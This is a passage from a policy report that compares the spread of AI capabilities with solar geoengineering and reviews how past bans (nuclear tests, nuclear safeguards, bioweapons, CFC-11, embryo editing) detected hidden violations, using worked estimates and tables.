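| Run an open model up to a year behind the frontier | A good consumer graphics card | Millions of people |

For a closed model, the number of actors who could deploy it depends on how well the developer guards the weights. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with versions saved during the process. A developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to another country that no copy survived. If thieves passed the weights to a small group, the authorities might stop the weights from spreading further, but could hardly confirm that they had succeeded.

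The number of actors rises most when a developer publishes a model, which any developer can do alone and nobody can reverse. Suppose nine developers have each trained a dangerous model, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. The chance that at least one publishes is about 17 per cent, and thousands of actors, instead of nine, could then use the model. Developers also change their policies on publication. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that Meta's chief executive argued for open models in 2024, before the company moved towards closed ones. Baidu, a Chinese company, moved towards open models after DeepSeek's success.

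### How fast does the number grow?

The cost of training a model to a given level falls as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, and the two effects multiply. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that this cost falls about a thousandfold in five years, or fourfold each year. If better algorithms account for a factor of three each year, cheaper chips need to contribute a factor of only 1.33.

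Suppose that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year. A tenfold fall then takes

ln 10 / ln *r* years.

The table also shows how long it would take before a training run that now needs 10,000 chips for 100 days could be done in 100 days on 16 chips, the largest cluster the MIRI draft would allow outside declared facilities. The calculation ignores memory limits, which could make training on so few chips impractical.

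| Fall in required computing power each year | Tenfold fall | From 10,000 chips to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 5.9 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |

Researchers disagree widely about the rate. Barnett cites estimates ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Kembery cites two older, lower estimates. In a study of image recognition, efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew 1.7-fold a year. In a study of language models, it doubled every 8.4 months (with a margin of error from 5.3 to 13 months), or grew 2.7-fold a year.

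The saving in computing power depends on the scale of training and the task. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI notes that some advances, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save proportionally more computing power in larger training runs. It also looks at small models that learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model. This reduced the computing power they needed severalfold on a test of science questions, but by more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. An estimate based on one test could therefore greatly understate the computing power a newcomer would need to match a leading model on all tasks. But someone who wants to misuse a model may need only one narrow skill, so the larger saving may be the relevant figure for them.

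The rates also cover only the final training run, and developers use more computing power on experiments than on that run. A latecomer can skip some of those experiments but not all. For actors with a few thousand chips and little research experience, the table probably underestimates how long it would take before they could train such a model themselves.

Most actors will not need to train a powerful system themselves, because they can wait for someone else to publish one. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by four months on average. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index in January, less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150, and took roughly an eleventh of the computing power to train. Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on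 Claude's outputs, so better algorithms may explain only part of the difference.

The lag appears to be longer for cyber attacks. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But general benchmarks are weak evidence of hacking ability, and even on the tests that Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 in only 12 of 35. In October, Epoch AI estimated that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, near the bottom of Amodei's range.

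### Can the leaders stay ahead?

Older capabilities get cheaper as algorithms improve, but the leaders benefit from better algorithms too, so newcomers do not catch up for that reason alone. Scher and Thiergart conclude that if a policy concerns only the highest capabilities at a given time, watching the actors with the most computing power may be enough. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) makes a similar point about training spread over many small sites. More actors may be able to train advanced models this way, but the largest cloud companies can quickly adopt any technique that works better than their own.

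In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as two of its Chinese competitors, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), combined. Epoch AI thinks such companies can make up part of the difference by training on the outputs of leading models, but probably not all of it. The leaders could keep their best models for themselves or for selected customers, which would leave competitors with fewer outputs to learn from. The leaders may also pull further ahead by using those models in their own research. If so, only a few developers would have the most dangerous capabilities and the best tools for defence for a time.

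Whether that time is long enough depends on how quickly defenders can use it. The infrastructure operators that regained Mythos 5 early had only a few days' head start, and finding a flaw first doesn't protect anyone until users install the fix. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them, so an attacker could use the fixes to find the flaws.

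A lead also helps less against dangers that don't depend on relative strength. A model capable enough to help someone design a pathogen remains dangerous after the leaders have built stronger ones. At the lags measured in 2026, defenders would have about four to seven months to prepare before anyone could download an equivalent model. Open models could then keep improving unless their developers held them back.

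Barnett would slow the spread by limiting direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and encouraging them to rent computing power from large cloud companies instead. Small users would still have access, and the hardware would stay where a government could monitor it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain that chips are the natural thing to control because a seller can withhold a physical object, while data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. They also warn that such controls can concentrate power, and Barnett's proposal would give the cloud companies more power. The proposal would do little about the chips that small buyers already own, many of which could run an open model for years.

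## What does the proposed non-use agreement on solar geoengineering show?

Solar geoengineering means deliberately cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. Dozens of governments could probably afford to do this, and any one that did would change the climate for all the others. None has done it yet. Since 2022, a group of academics has campaigned for an agreement in which states would commit not to develop or use it.

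### Cheap enough for one country

The leading method is stratospheric aerosol injection. Aircraft would carry sulphur dioxide, or a material that produces it, to a height of about 20 kilometres, where the gas would form tiny droplets that reflect a little sunlight. Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by 0.5 °C for a few years, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. Sulphur particles near the ground fall as acid rain within days or weeks, but in the stratosphere they typically last 12 to 18 months, according to Roberts (2026), *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?* A government that wanted lasting cooling would therefore have to keep repeating the flights.

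In 2018, Gernot Wagner and Wake Smith estimated that a solar geoengineering programme to halve the projected growth in the warming effect of greenhouse gases would cost about $3.5 billion to develop and an average of $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years. The estimate covers only direct costs, not any damage to other countries. In Physics World's *Could an anti global warming atmospheric spraying program really work*, Wagner says that dozens of countries could fund such a programme and that the technology is not particularly exotic.

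Little in international law would stop them. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, points out that national sovereignty doesn't clearly extend to the stratosphere and that no treaty covers the deliberate, non-hostile release of aerosols there. States have a general duty to prevent harm across borders, but it is mainly procedural, and such harm is hard to prove.

Countries would also disagree about how much cooling they want. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, a July 2026 briefing from the British Parliament's science office, reports that some methods might reduce climate risk globally while increasing it in some regions. A country with deadly heatwaves might want a lot of cooling, while one that expected to lose rainfall might want none.

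### The free-driver problem

Emissions cuts suffer from free riders because each country pays for its own cuts but shares the benefit with everyone. Solar geoengineering has the opposite problem, since it costs so little that the country that wants the most cooling can cool the whole world, whether or not the others agree. Wagner and the economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free-driver" effect, which Weitzman analysed in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities* (2015).

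Suppose five countries would like 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.5 °C of cooling. Any of them can add cooling at negligible cost, and none can remove it. The fifth country will add whatever it takes to reach 1.5 °C, and the others will add nothing. If country *i* prefers a level *xᵢ*, the world therefore gets

*G* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *xₙ*).

At 1.5 °C, the gaps between what the five countries wanted and what they got add up to 4.8 °C. At the middle country's preference of 0.4 °C, the gaps would add up to 1.9 °C.

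Weitzman's remedy is a vote that requires more than a simple majority. If each degree of excess cooling does three times as much harm as each degree of missing cooling, more cooling reduces the total harm only when more than three-quarters of the countries want it. In the example, four of the five countries would have to agree, so cooling would stop at 0.2 °C.

The unilateralist's curse results from errors of judgement, but nobody in this model makes a mistake. Sharing evidence would therefore not solve the free-driver problem, because the fifth country might know all the facts and still want 1.5 °C.

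### Five commitments

In *Solar geoengineering*, Biermann, Oomen and colleagues (2022) conclude that no existing institution could fairly decide how to use the technology. Countries would have to agree on how much to cool the planet, for how long, where to release the material and how to compensate for any harm. The poorest countries would need real control, which the countries able to develop the technology are unlikely to give them. The UN Security Council can enforce its decisions, but not against its five permanent members.

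They therefore propose an agreement with five commitments. Their proposal does not discuss what evidence could reveal a breach, so the right-hand column of the table adds it.

| Commitment | Likely evidence of a breach |
|---|---|
| No public funding for developing the technology | Budgets and grant records |
| No outdoor experiments in areas under the state's jurisdiction | Permits, witnesses and local measurements |
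| No patents, including for supporting technology such as converted aircraft | Patent registers |
| No deployment, even of technology that others have developed | Flights and plumes |
| No support for it as a policy option in international bodies | Votes and public statements |

Only the fourth commitment in the proposed agreement concerns use. Biermann and colleagues want to act before that stage because they expect research to make deployment seem normal. Research programmes create expertise, equipment and interest groups that favour continuing, and the prospect of cheap cooling gives energy companies and oil-dependent countries an argument for delaying emission cuts. That delay could occur even if nobody ever released an aerosol. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could fully understand the effects before deployment, so studying the technology first and deciding later might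 never produce the knowledge needed for the decision.

The proposal would not restrict ordinary climate and atmospheric research. It could also exempt some local methods, such as making surfaces more reflective. Its supporters have not settled whether the ban should be permanent. In *Towards a Non-Use Regime on Solar Geoengineering*, Gupta, Biermann and colleagues (2024) think that even computer modelling of solar geoengineering could continue if governments chose a milder version. They add that aerosol injection would need dedicated high-altitude aircraft, which inspectors could distinguish from other aircraft, so a ban could cover them too.

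Supporters have suggested three ways to reach an agreement. Campaign groups, universities and research funders could adopt their own restrictions and then press governments to follow, much as campaigners did with landmines. A regional body such as the African Union could write a treaty for its members. Or a few like-minded states could start a club and invite others to join. None of these routes requires the most powerful states to consent at the start.

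### Where the proposal stood in 2026

By 2026, more than 600 academics supported the agreement, but governments had not begun to negotiate it. African environment ministers had called for a non-use mechanism. Mexico had announced a ban on experiments after Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide there without the government's knowledge. Kerry, Gupta and Hughes, who support non-use, describe a 2024 proposal for the United Nations to convene an expert group on the technology's benefits and risks. The sponsors withdrew it when countries could not agree.

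Other governments have taken positions between a ban and support. In April 2026, the Council of the European Union called for a moratorium on deployment, which would reinforce an existing one under the Convention on Biological Diversity. Church (2026), in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire*, welcomes this but wants the EU to back a permanent ban. India's government think tank has set up a working group on risks and governance, according to *Monthly Solar Geoengineering Updates (May'2026)* (2026). The British government has no plans to deploy the technology, but a body it sponsors is funding five small outdoor experiments. Britain could therefore accept the fourth commitment today but would have to change its research policy to accept the first two.

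On 12 May 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a working paper that found solar geoengineering was not "a viable climate response". UNEP also recommended more research, including outdoor experiments. SRM360's *UNEP Report on SRM Draws Mixed Reactions From Experts* collected responses to the paper.

In *Precaution Means Non-Use*, Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues (2026) accept UNEP's finding but reject its recommendation. UNEP concedes that field experiments can't show how the global climate would respond to solar geoengineering. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues add that no experiment can settle who should control the world's temperature, or what recourse people would have if that control harmed them. Consulting the most exposed communities would not give them the power to refuse.

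The two sides also interpret the precautionary principle differently. UNEP takes it to require careful, coordinated oversight. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues take it to require that developers first show the technology is safe and governable. If nobody can fully understand the effects before deployment, developers could never meet that standard, and even a ban described as temporary would have no realistic end.

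### The case against a ban

Opponents of a ban argue that a government facing a climate emergency might deploy the technology anyway, with less knowledge of the side effects. The remaining uncertainty is large. Roberts mentions a factor-of-two disagreement about basic aerosol physics. Outdoor tests that release between a kilogram and a tonne of material could improve the models, although they couldn't resolve the regional effects of a global programme. The opponents' argument is therefore a good one against the ban on experiments, but a weaker one against the ban on deployment.

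A ban on public funding could also leave the field to private companies. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American start-up, has raised $60 million in venture capital. LatestLY quotes Cynthia Scharf of the Centre for Future Generations, who worries that private money is "not accountable to anyone". The bans on patents and outdoor experiments would limit what such companies could do in member states, but a company could move to a state that hadn't joined.

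In the free-driver model, the effect of a non-use agreement depends on who joins. If the four countries that want the least cooling sign, the fifth still provides the full 1.5 °C. If only the fifth signs, cooling falls to 0.6 °C. So far the strongest support has come from African and Pacific states, while the United States, Brazil and Saudi Arabia blocked a UN proposal in 2019 that would only have assessed the technology. Biermann and colleagues argue that a broad coalition would discourage funders and companies everywhere and could win votes in international bodies. That might slow development, but it would do little to deter a government that had already decided it needed cooling.

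The 2022 proposal also did not provide for inspections or penalties. Gupta and colleagues have since listed options from other treaties, though governments would still have to agree on them. These include fact-finding missions, a public register of research, sanctions on states, and national laws with criminal penalties for companies.

In *Geoengineering and the Myth of Unilateralism*, Joshua Horton (2011) questions whether a state would act alone. It could start the flights by itself, but it could not control whether others ran programmes with conflicting aims, tried to cancel out the cooling, or retaliated in other ways. Effective deployment needs coordination over many years, so a state has good reason to seek partners before it begins.

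Horton's argument applies best to countries that depend on others for trade or protection, and less well to a great power that others can't easily coerce. A few states working together could also deploy solar geoengineering without the rest of the world's consent. But if Horton is right, the deployment that the ban is meant to prevent is less likely than its supporters fear, and the ban would be easier to keep because few members would be tempted to break it.

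### Could anyone keep a programme secret?

*A Scenario of Solar Geoengineering Governance* (Schenuit, Gilligan and Viswamohanan, 2021) describes an exercise set in 2040. Nine countries vulnerable to climate change, including India, Egypt, Mexico and Australia, reveal that they have secretly run a small pilot programme for three years. It reduces the energy warming the planet by 0.1 watts per square metre. They offer to hold it at that level for two years, but will expand it on their own if the world hasn't agreed on a joint programme by then.

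Two teams advised an imaginary bloc of great powers on how to respond. One treated the pilot mainly as a threat to the bloc's power. It proposed asking the Security Council to forbid any expansion and secretly offering India a permanent seat on the Council in exchange for leaving the coalition. The other team proposed publicly condemning a small group of countries for acting without the rest, but also opening negotiations, with an interim decision-making body and independent monitoring. In both cases, the nine countries had strengthened their position by revealing a programme that was already running.

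The exercise assumed that the countries could keep the secret, and a rough calculation suggests that this would be difficult. Pinatubo put about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and had a peak effect of about 3 watts per square metre. If the effect is proportional to the amount, and the particles last 15 months on average, the pilot would need

17 million × (0.1 / 3) ÷ 1.25 ≈ 450,000 tonnes a year.

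Wagner and Smith's programme would use 4,000 flights to deliver 200,000 tonnes in its first year. At that rate, the secret pilot would take about 9,000 flights a year with the same aircraft, or 25 a day. Smith told Physics World that even 4,000 flights by airliner-sized aircraft at unusual altitudes would be too many to hide.

Smith, Alberola and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *On the detectability by uninvolved parties of covert stratospheric aerosol injection programs*. Satellites that already monitor sulphur pollution from factories and power stations could detect the plumes soon after release, and observers could spot the aircraft. The paper finds that an outside country could notice a programme long before it was large enough to affect that country's climate. Small experiments could easily remain secret, but their effects on the ground would be negligible. Smith also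 took part in the 2018 study, so the two assessments are not independent, but the argument about aircraft is easy to check because it follows from the tonnage.

Instruments that detect sulphur dioxide would miss the solid non-sulphate particles that some developers propose using. The aircraft would still be visible, and other instruments could measure the particles.

| Method | What it could notice | When |
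|---|---|---|
| Existing sulphur satellites | Plumes from a programme still too small to affect other countries' climates | Soon after release |
| Sightings of aircraft | A fleet making thousands of high flights | During the first year or earlier |
| Balloons with instruments | Smaller amounts of aerosol than satellites can detect | When a balloon samples the affected air |
| A proposed infrared satellite | Very weak injections of sulphur dioxide | Within hours to a few days, in simulations |
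| Temperature records | The cooling itself | Probably only after years |

The balloons are part of a network that NOAA (2024), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, was building because satellites could not detect small quantities of aerosol. The figures for the proposed satellite come from Sellitto, Kosary and colleagues (2026), who tested the concept on simulated observations. Temperature records are the least useful source, because a pilot of 0.1 watts per square metre would eventually cool the world by less than a tenth of a degree, which would be hard to distinguish from natural year-to-year variation.

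Monitoring could also get worse. *Securing continuity in climate monitoring*, from the non-profit research organisation Reflective, warns that several important systems will reach the end of their working lives before replacements are operating. Reflective also wants scientists to model how different geoengineering programmes would look to outside observers, so that monitors could tell them from natural changes such as volcanic eruptions. This research would help enforce a ban, which is a reason to define the prohibited research narrowly.

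Good monitoring can also show that a country suspected of covert deployment is innocent. GSMinfo's *Вчені змоделювали, що буде, якщо людство спробує охолодити Землю*, a report in Ukrainian, describes a negotiation exercise at Queen Mary University of London. Scientists, military officers and former officials played governments, companies and campaign groups. After reports of suspicious research flights, the American and Chinese delegations accused each other and walked out. Some of the suspicions were groundless, but the delegations left convinced that their rivals had secret programmes, and the exercise ended without an agreement. Shared measurements might have removed some of these suspicions, though the delegations also refused rules that could limit their own research.

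### How AI compares

| | Aerosol injection | Powerful AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical signal** | Thousands of high flights a year, and plumes that satellites can detect | A few dozen chips in an ordinary building can be enough to run a model |
| **Continuous effort** | Years of flights for a lasting effect | A finished model has its full abilities from the first day |
| **Capable actors** | Dozens of governments, but hardly any individuals | About nine developers can train a frontier model, and thousands of organisations can run a large open-weight one |
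| **Reversibility** | Most particles fall out within a year or two, but suddenly stopping a large programme would cause rapid warming | A developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall published weights |
| **Private profit** | A small trade in "cooling credits" and some venture capital | Paying customers, and faster research for the developer |

Larger aerosol releases do more harm and are easier to detect. Secretly releasing a few kilograms breaks the ban on outdoor experiments but does almost no damage, while a programme large enough to harm another country requires a fleet of aircraft. A non-use agreement can therefore work even if small breaches often go undetected. The same is true of AI only for uses that need very many chips. If one copy of a model can find a flaw in widely used encryption, one of the smallest breaches may do the most harm.

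An aerosol programme takes more continuous effort than using an AI system, which affects what governments can do after they notice a breach. If they detected an aerosol programme in its first months, they would have years to negotiate before its effects became large, and most of the material already released would fall out of the atmosphere on its own. With AI, governments may have to respond before the first successful use. A copied file also doesn't decay, so stopping one operator doesn't make the other copies less useful.

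Publishing model weights closely fits the free-driver model. The developer willing to publish the most capable model sets the level of capability available to everyone, which other developers can raise but not lower. An agreement among cautious developers would change little if the developer most willing to publish stayed outside it, just as the four countries in the example could not prevent 1.5 °C of cooling.

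The five commitments would also have less influence on AI than on solar geoengineering. Worldwide funding for solar geoengineering research totaled about $340 million between 2007 and 2025. About half was public, so governments could slow the field considerably by withdrawing their money. A single cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs roughly nine to 15 times that total, and companies pay for most such clusters themselves. AI companies can also protect their methods through secrecy instead of patents and run experiments indoors. To restrict AI before deployment, an agreement would need to control something developers can't do without, such as chips, as the MIRI draft does. It would also face an established industry with customers and revenue to defend, whereas the campaign against solar geoengineering began before the technology had either.

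## How did earlier bans cope with hidden violations?

Nobody has yet tried to hide a solar geoengineering programme, so the belief that outsiders would notice one is based on calculation. But governments, companies and at least one scientist have secretly broken rules on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, an ozone-destroying gas and the editing of human embryos. How long they went undetected depended largely on whether the activity left a trace that outsiders could measure.

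### Nuclear tests

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, and neither came from a technical expert. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

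An invented example gives an idea of what four more visits might have been worth. Suppose seismometers record 50 ambiguous tremors in a year, and five of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose three sites at random, the chance that they visit at least one test site is

1 − (45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48) ≈ 0.28.

With seven visits it is about 0.55. Inspectors with good seismic data would choose better than at random, but a state that tested only once would still have had a fair chance of escaping detection under either offer.

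The talks on a full ban failed. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which would have required inspections. The superpowers went on testing underground, where most of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests have taken place.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. It has 187 signatories but cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States, China and Russia. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO, already runs 307 of a planned 337 monitoring facilities, which record tremors and sound waves and sample the air for radioactive material. They detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. In October 2025, the organisation claimed that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion anywhere on the planet" (CTBTO).

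On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and preparing for others with yields in the hundreds of tons. NPR's *The U.S. claims China is conducting secret nuclear tests* (2026) reported that he also accused China of "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. China called the claims "outright lies" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. President Trump had ordered the Pentagon in October 2025 to resume testing on an "equal basis" with Russia and China.

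CTBTO (2026) replied on the same day that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. It said the network can detect explosions equivalent to at least about 500 tonnes of TNT, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Eleven days later, the State Department released its evidence. A station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event. Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said it was very unlikely to be anything but an explosion. In a second statement, CTBTO (2026) confirmed two very small events 12 seconds apart, far below the network's detection limit, and said the data could not establish their cause.

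Independent experts were also unsure. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that monitors nuclear tests, told NPR that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion (*U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). But the signal was weak and came from a single station, so he could neither confirm nor rule out a test.

In *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, Kitov (2026) searched the recordings with a more sensitive method, which compares incoming signals with those of known earlier events nearby. He found 30 events over three days in a region where the official bulletin listed one. Their timing suggests that mining and other industrial work caused most of them. The result shows how much routine processing misses, but a computer picked out the events and no analyst has checked them, so it doesn't settle whether one of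 them was a bomb.

Kitov estimates that hiding an explosion of about 1,000 tonnes by decoupling would take a cavity some 20 metres in radius, and radioactive gas might still escape through cracks in the rock. A long tunnel is easier to dig than a round cavity and weakens the signal by a factor of five to ten. If the signal grows in proportion to the yield, a tunnel test of 2,500 to 5,000 tonnes could therefore produce the same signal as an ordinary test of 500 tonnes.

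Even proof of a small explosion might not settle whether a country had broken the treaty. The arms control expert Jeffrey Lewis told NPR that the treaty does not define an explosion, and that China and Russia may think it permits very small nuclear chain reactions. Inspectors can't visit Lop Nur to check for tests, because the treaty's provisions for inspections and formal consultation apply only once it is in force. Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, reported in April 2026 that the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, was "way less confident" about explosions below 500 tonnes. But the CTBTO's monitoring network has also dispelled suspicion. When people on social media took two tremors in Iran in 2024 for secret tests, the analysis showed that they were entirely consistent with earthquakes.

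The United States is trying to improve detection of small, muffled explosions. At the end of September 2026 it set off 16 tons of ordinary explosive underground in Nevada, the second in a series of experiments imitating the alleged Chinese test. CNN's *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* also described informal talks between the two countries about visiting each other's nuclear laboratories, which Chinese officials first proposed. Some former American officials doubted that China was serious. Visits could make future testing harder to hide, but they might reveal little about a single small explosion in 2020.

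### Nuclear programmes that inspectors missed

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, obliges all but five of its members to forgo nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections of their civilian nuclear sites. For the first two decades, inspectors mainly checked that nuclear material was where governments had declared it to be, and used seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. In 2004 the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, cited estimates that at least 40 countries had the knowledge to build a bomb.

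Through the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists did undeclared work elsewhere on the same site. The scale of Iraq's secret programme emerged only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to give inspectors far wider access. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) says that the safeguards had largely missed the programme, and that it exposed gaps concerning undeclared sites and foreign purchases.

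In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors found a problem within months. In 1992 their samples of plutonium and nuclear waste did not match the government's account of how much plutonium it had separated. North Korea then refused them access to two suspected waste sites. Early detection did not lead to a lasting halt, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

After these two cases, the IAEA and its members drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must declare much more of their nuclear industry and admit inspectors to more places at short notice. Inspectors may take dust samples from surfaces, because a few particles of enriched uranium can reveal past work. But they still have to know where to go. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, after Iran had hidden parts of its enrichment work for about 18 years. Dust samples then helped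 inspectors check Iran's explanations.

Allison and Herzog argue that detection tends to improve in jumps, after a crisis exposes a failure, while the means of concealment improve continuously because companies develop and sell them for other purposes. In their model, concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, and an undetected programme becomes more likely once concealment overtakes detection. They chose these numbers to represent the advantage detectors have today, so the model can't forecast when that advantage will end. Their warning about institutions that learn only from failure fits the record of Iraq and Iran well.

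Nuclear safeguards have a physical advantage. A team can assemble a weapon in a small laboratory, but producing the enriched uranium or plutonium for it generally takes large installations or gives off detectable emissions. Inspectors therefore concentrate on production. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although fear of detection is only one reason others have not built them.

### Biological weapons

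The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the convention's three official custodians, had a veto.

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, produced vaccines and other medical goods while its institutes worked on weapons. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government said in 1980 that it suspected the laboratory, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

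Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin confirmed its existence in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) then mapped where the victims had been and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory.

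States spent much of the 1990s negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Inspection was technically difficult because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. According to War on the Rocks, disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls also contributed to the failure. The convention may still have discouraged some governments from starting programmes, but without inspections it is hard to know how many.

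### CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. The gas destroys ozone in the stratosphere, and the Montreal Protocol required all countries to end its production by 2010, apart from minor exemptions. Many chemical plants could still have made it, since the process is old and well understood. Governments report their own production, but scientists can check the global total against the atmosphere, because the gas lasts about 50 years and spreads around the world. In any year,

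emissions = change in the amount in the air + amount destroyed.

In round numbers, if the air held 5 million tonnes of the gas, natural processes would destroy about 100,000 tonnes a year. If the total fell by only 50,000 tonnes, emissions must have replaced the other 50,000. Old refrigerators and foam still leak the gas, so emissions alone don't prove new production. An unexplained rise in emissions is much more suspicious.

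In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Montzka, Dutton and colleagues calculated that emissions had increased by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, although reported production had been close to zero since 2006. The atmospheric concentration of the gas had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half. Leaks from old products could not easily explain the change, so the researchers concluded that someone was probably making the gas again.

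The global measurements did not show who was responsible for the rise in CFC-11 emissions. In July 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that people at 18 Chinese foam companies had confirmed using CFC-11. Rigby, Park and colleagues supplied independent evidence in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019). They used stations on a South Korean island and a Japanese island, where concentrations rose when the wind came from polluted areas, and traced the air back with weather models. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. This increase accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise, and most of it came from around Shandong and Hebei provinces. Researchers could not locate the rest of the global rise because large parts of the world had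 no station close enough.

Exposing the breach worked. Chinese authorities inspected foam factories, and Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global emissions had fallen by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to about their level before the rise. The breach had lasted six or seven years, which was tolerable because the damage built up slowly and no single tonne made a decisive difference.

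### Gene-edited children and mirror life

By 2015, many laboratories could edit human embryos with CRISPR, a cheap method for changing DNA. That year, scientists at an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos before the safety questions were resolved and society broadly agreed. Chinese health rules had prohibited the practice since 2003.

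He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, began recruiting couples in 2017, and twin girls with edited genomes were born in October 2018. The public found out on 25 November, when the journalist Antonio Regalado reported on documents in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He Jiankui had registered the trial earlier that month and was about to present his work at another summit. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

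An embryo-editing project looks like ordinary fertility treatment from outside, and no instrument would have detected it. But some people knew. The Associated Press later reported that He Jiankui had told an American Nobel laureate about the pregnancy in April 2018, seven months before the news broke. An earlier report to the authorities might have prevented a third birth in 2019, from a separate pregnancy, but nobody could undo the earlier births.

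Biologists have tried to act earlier on mirror life. Many molecules in living things come in only one of two mirror-image forms. A bacterium built from the opposite forms might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. Nobody can build one yet, and *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) estimated that it would take at least a decade. The paper's 38 signatories, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, argued that nobody should create such organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders should not support the attempt.

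This restriction does little economic harm because no industry depends on mirror bacteria, and it allows research on individual mirror-image molecules, some of which may become medicines. It has no inspectors or penalties. So far it relies on the fact that nobody could create mirror bacteria without the cooperation of a small number of researchers and funders, which may change as the tools improve.

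### The cases side by side

| Rule | Capable actors | Available signal | Who noticed a breach | Time until notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No nuclear explosions (1996 treaty, not in force) | Nine states with nuclear weapons | Tremors, sound waves, radioactive material | The United States accuses China, and outside experts are unsure | Over five years from the alleged test to the public accusation |
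| No nuclear weapons for most states | At least 40 states with the knowledge | Production plants, nuclear material, foreign purchases | Inspectors in Iraq, after a war gave them access | About ten years |
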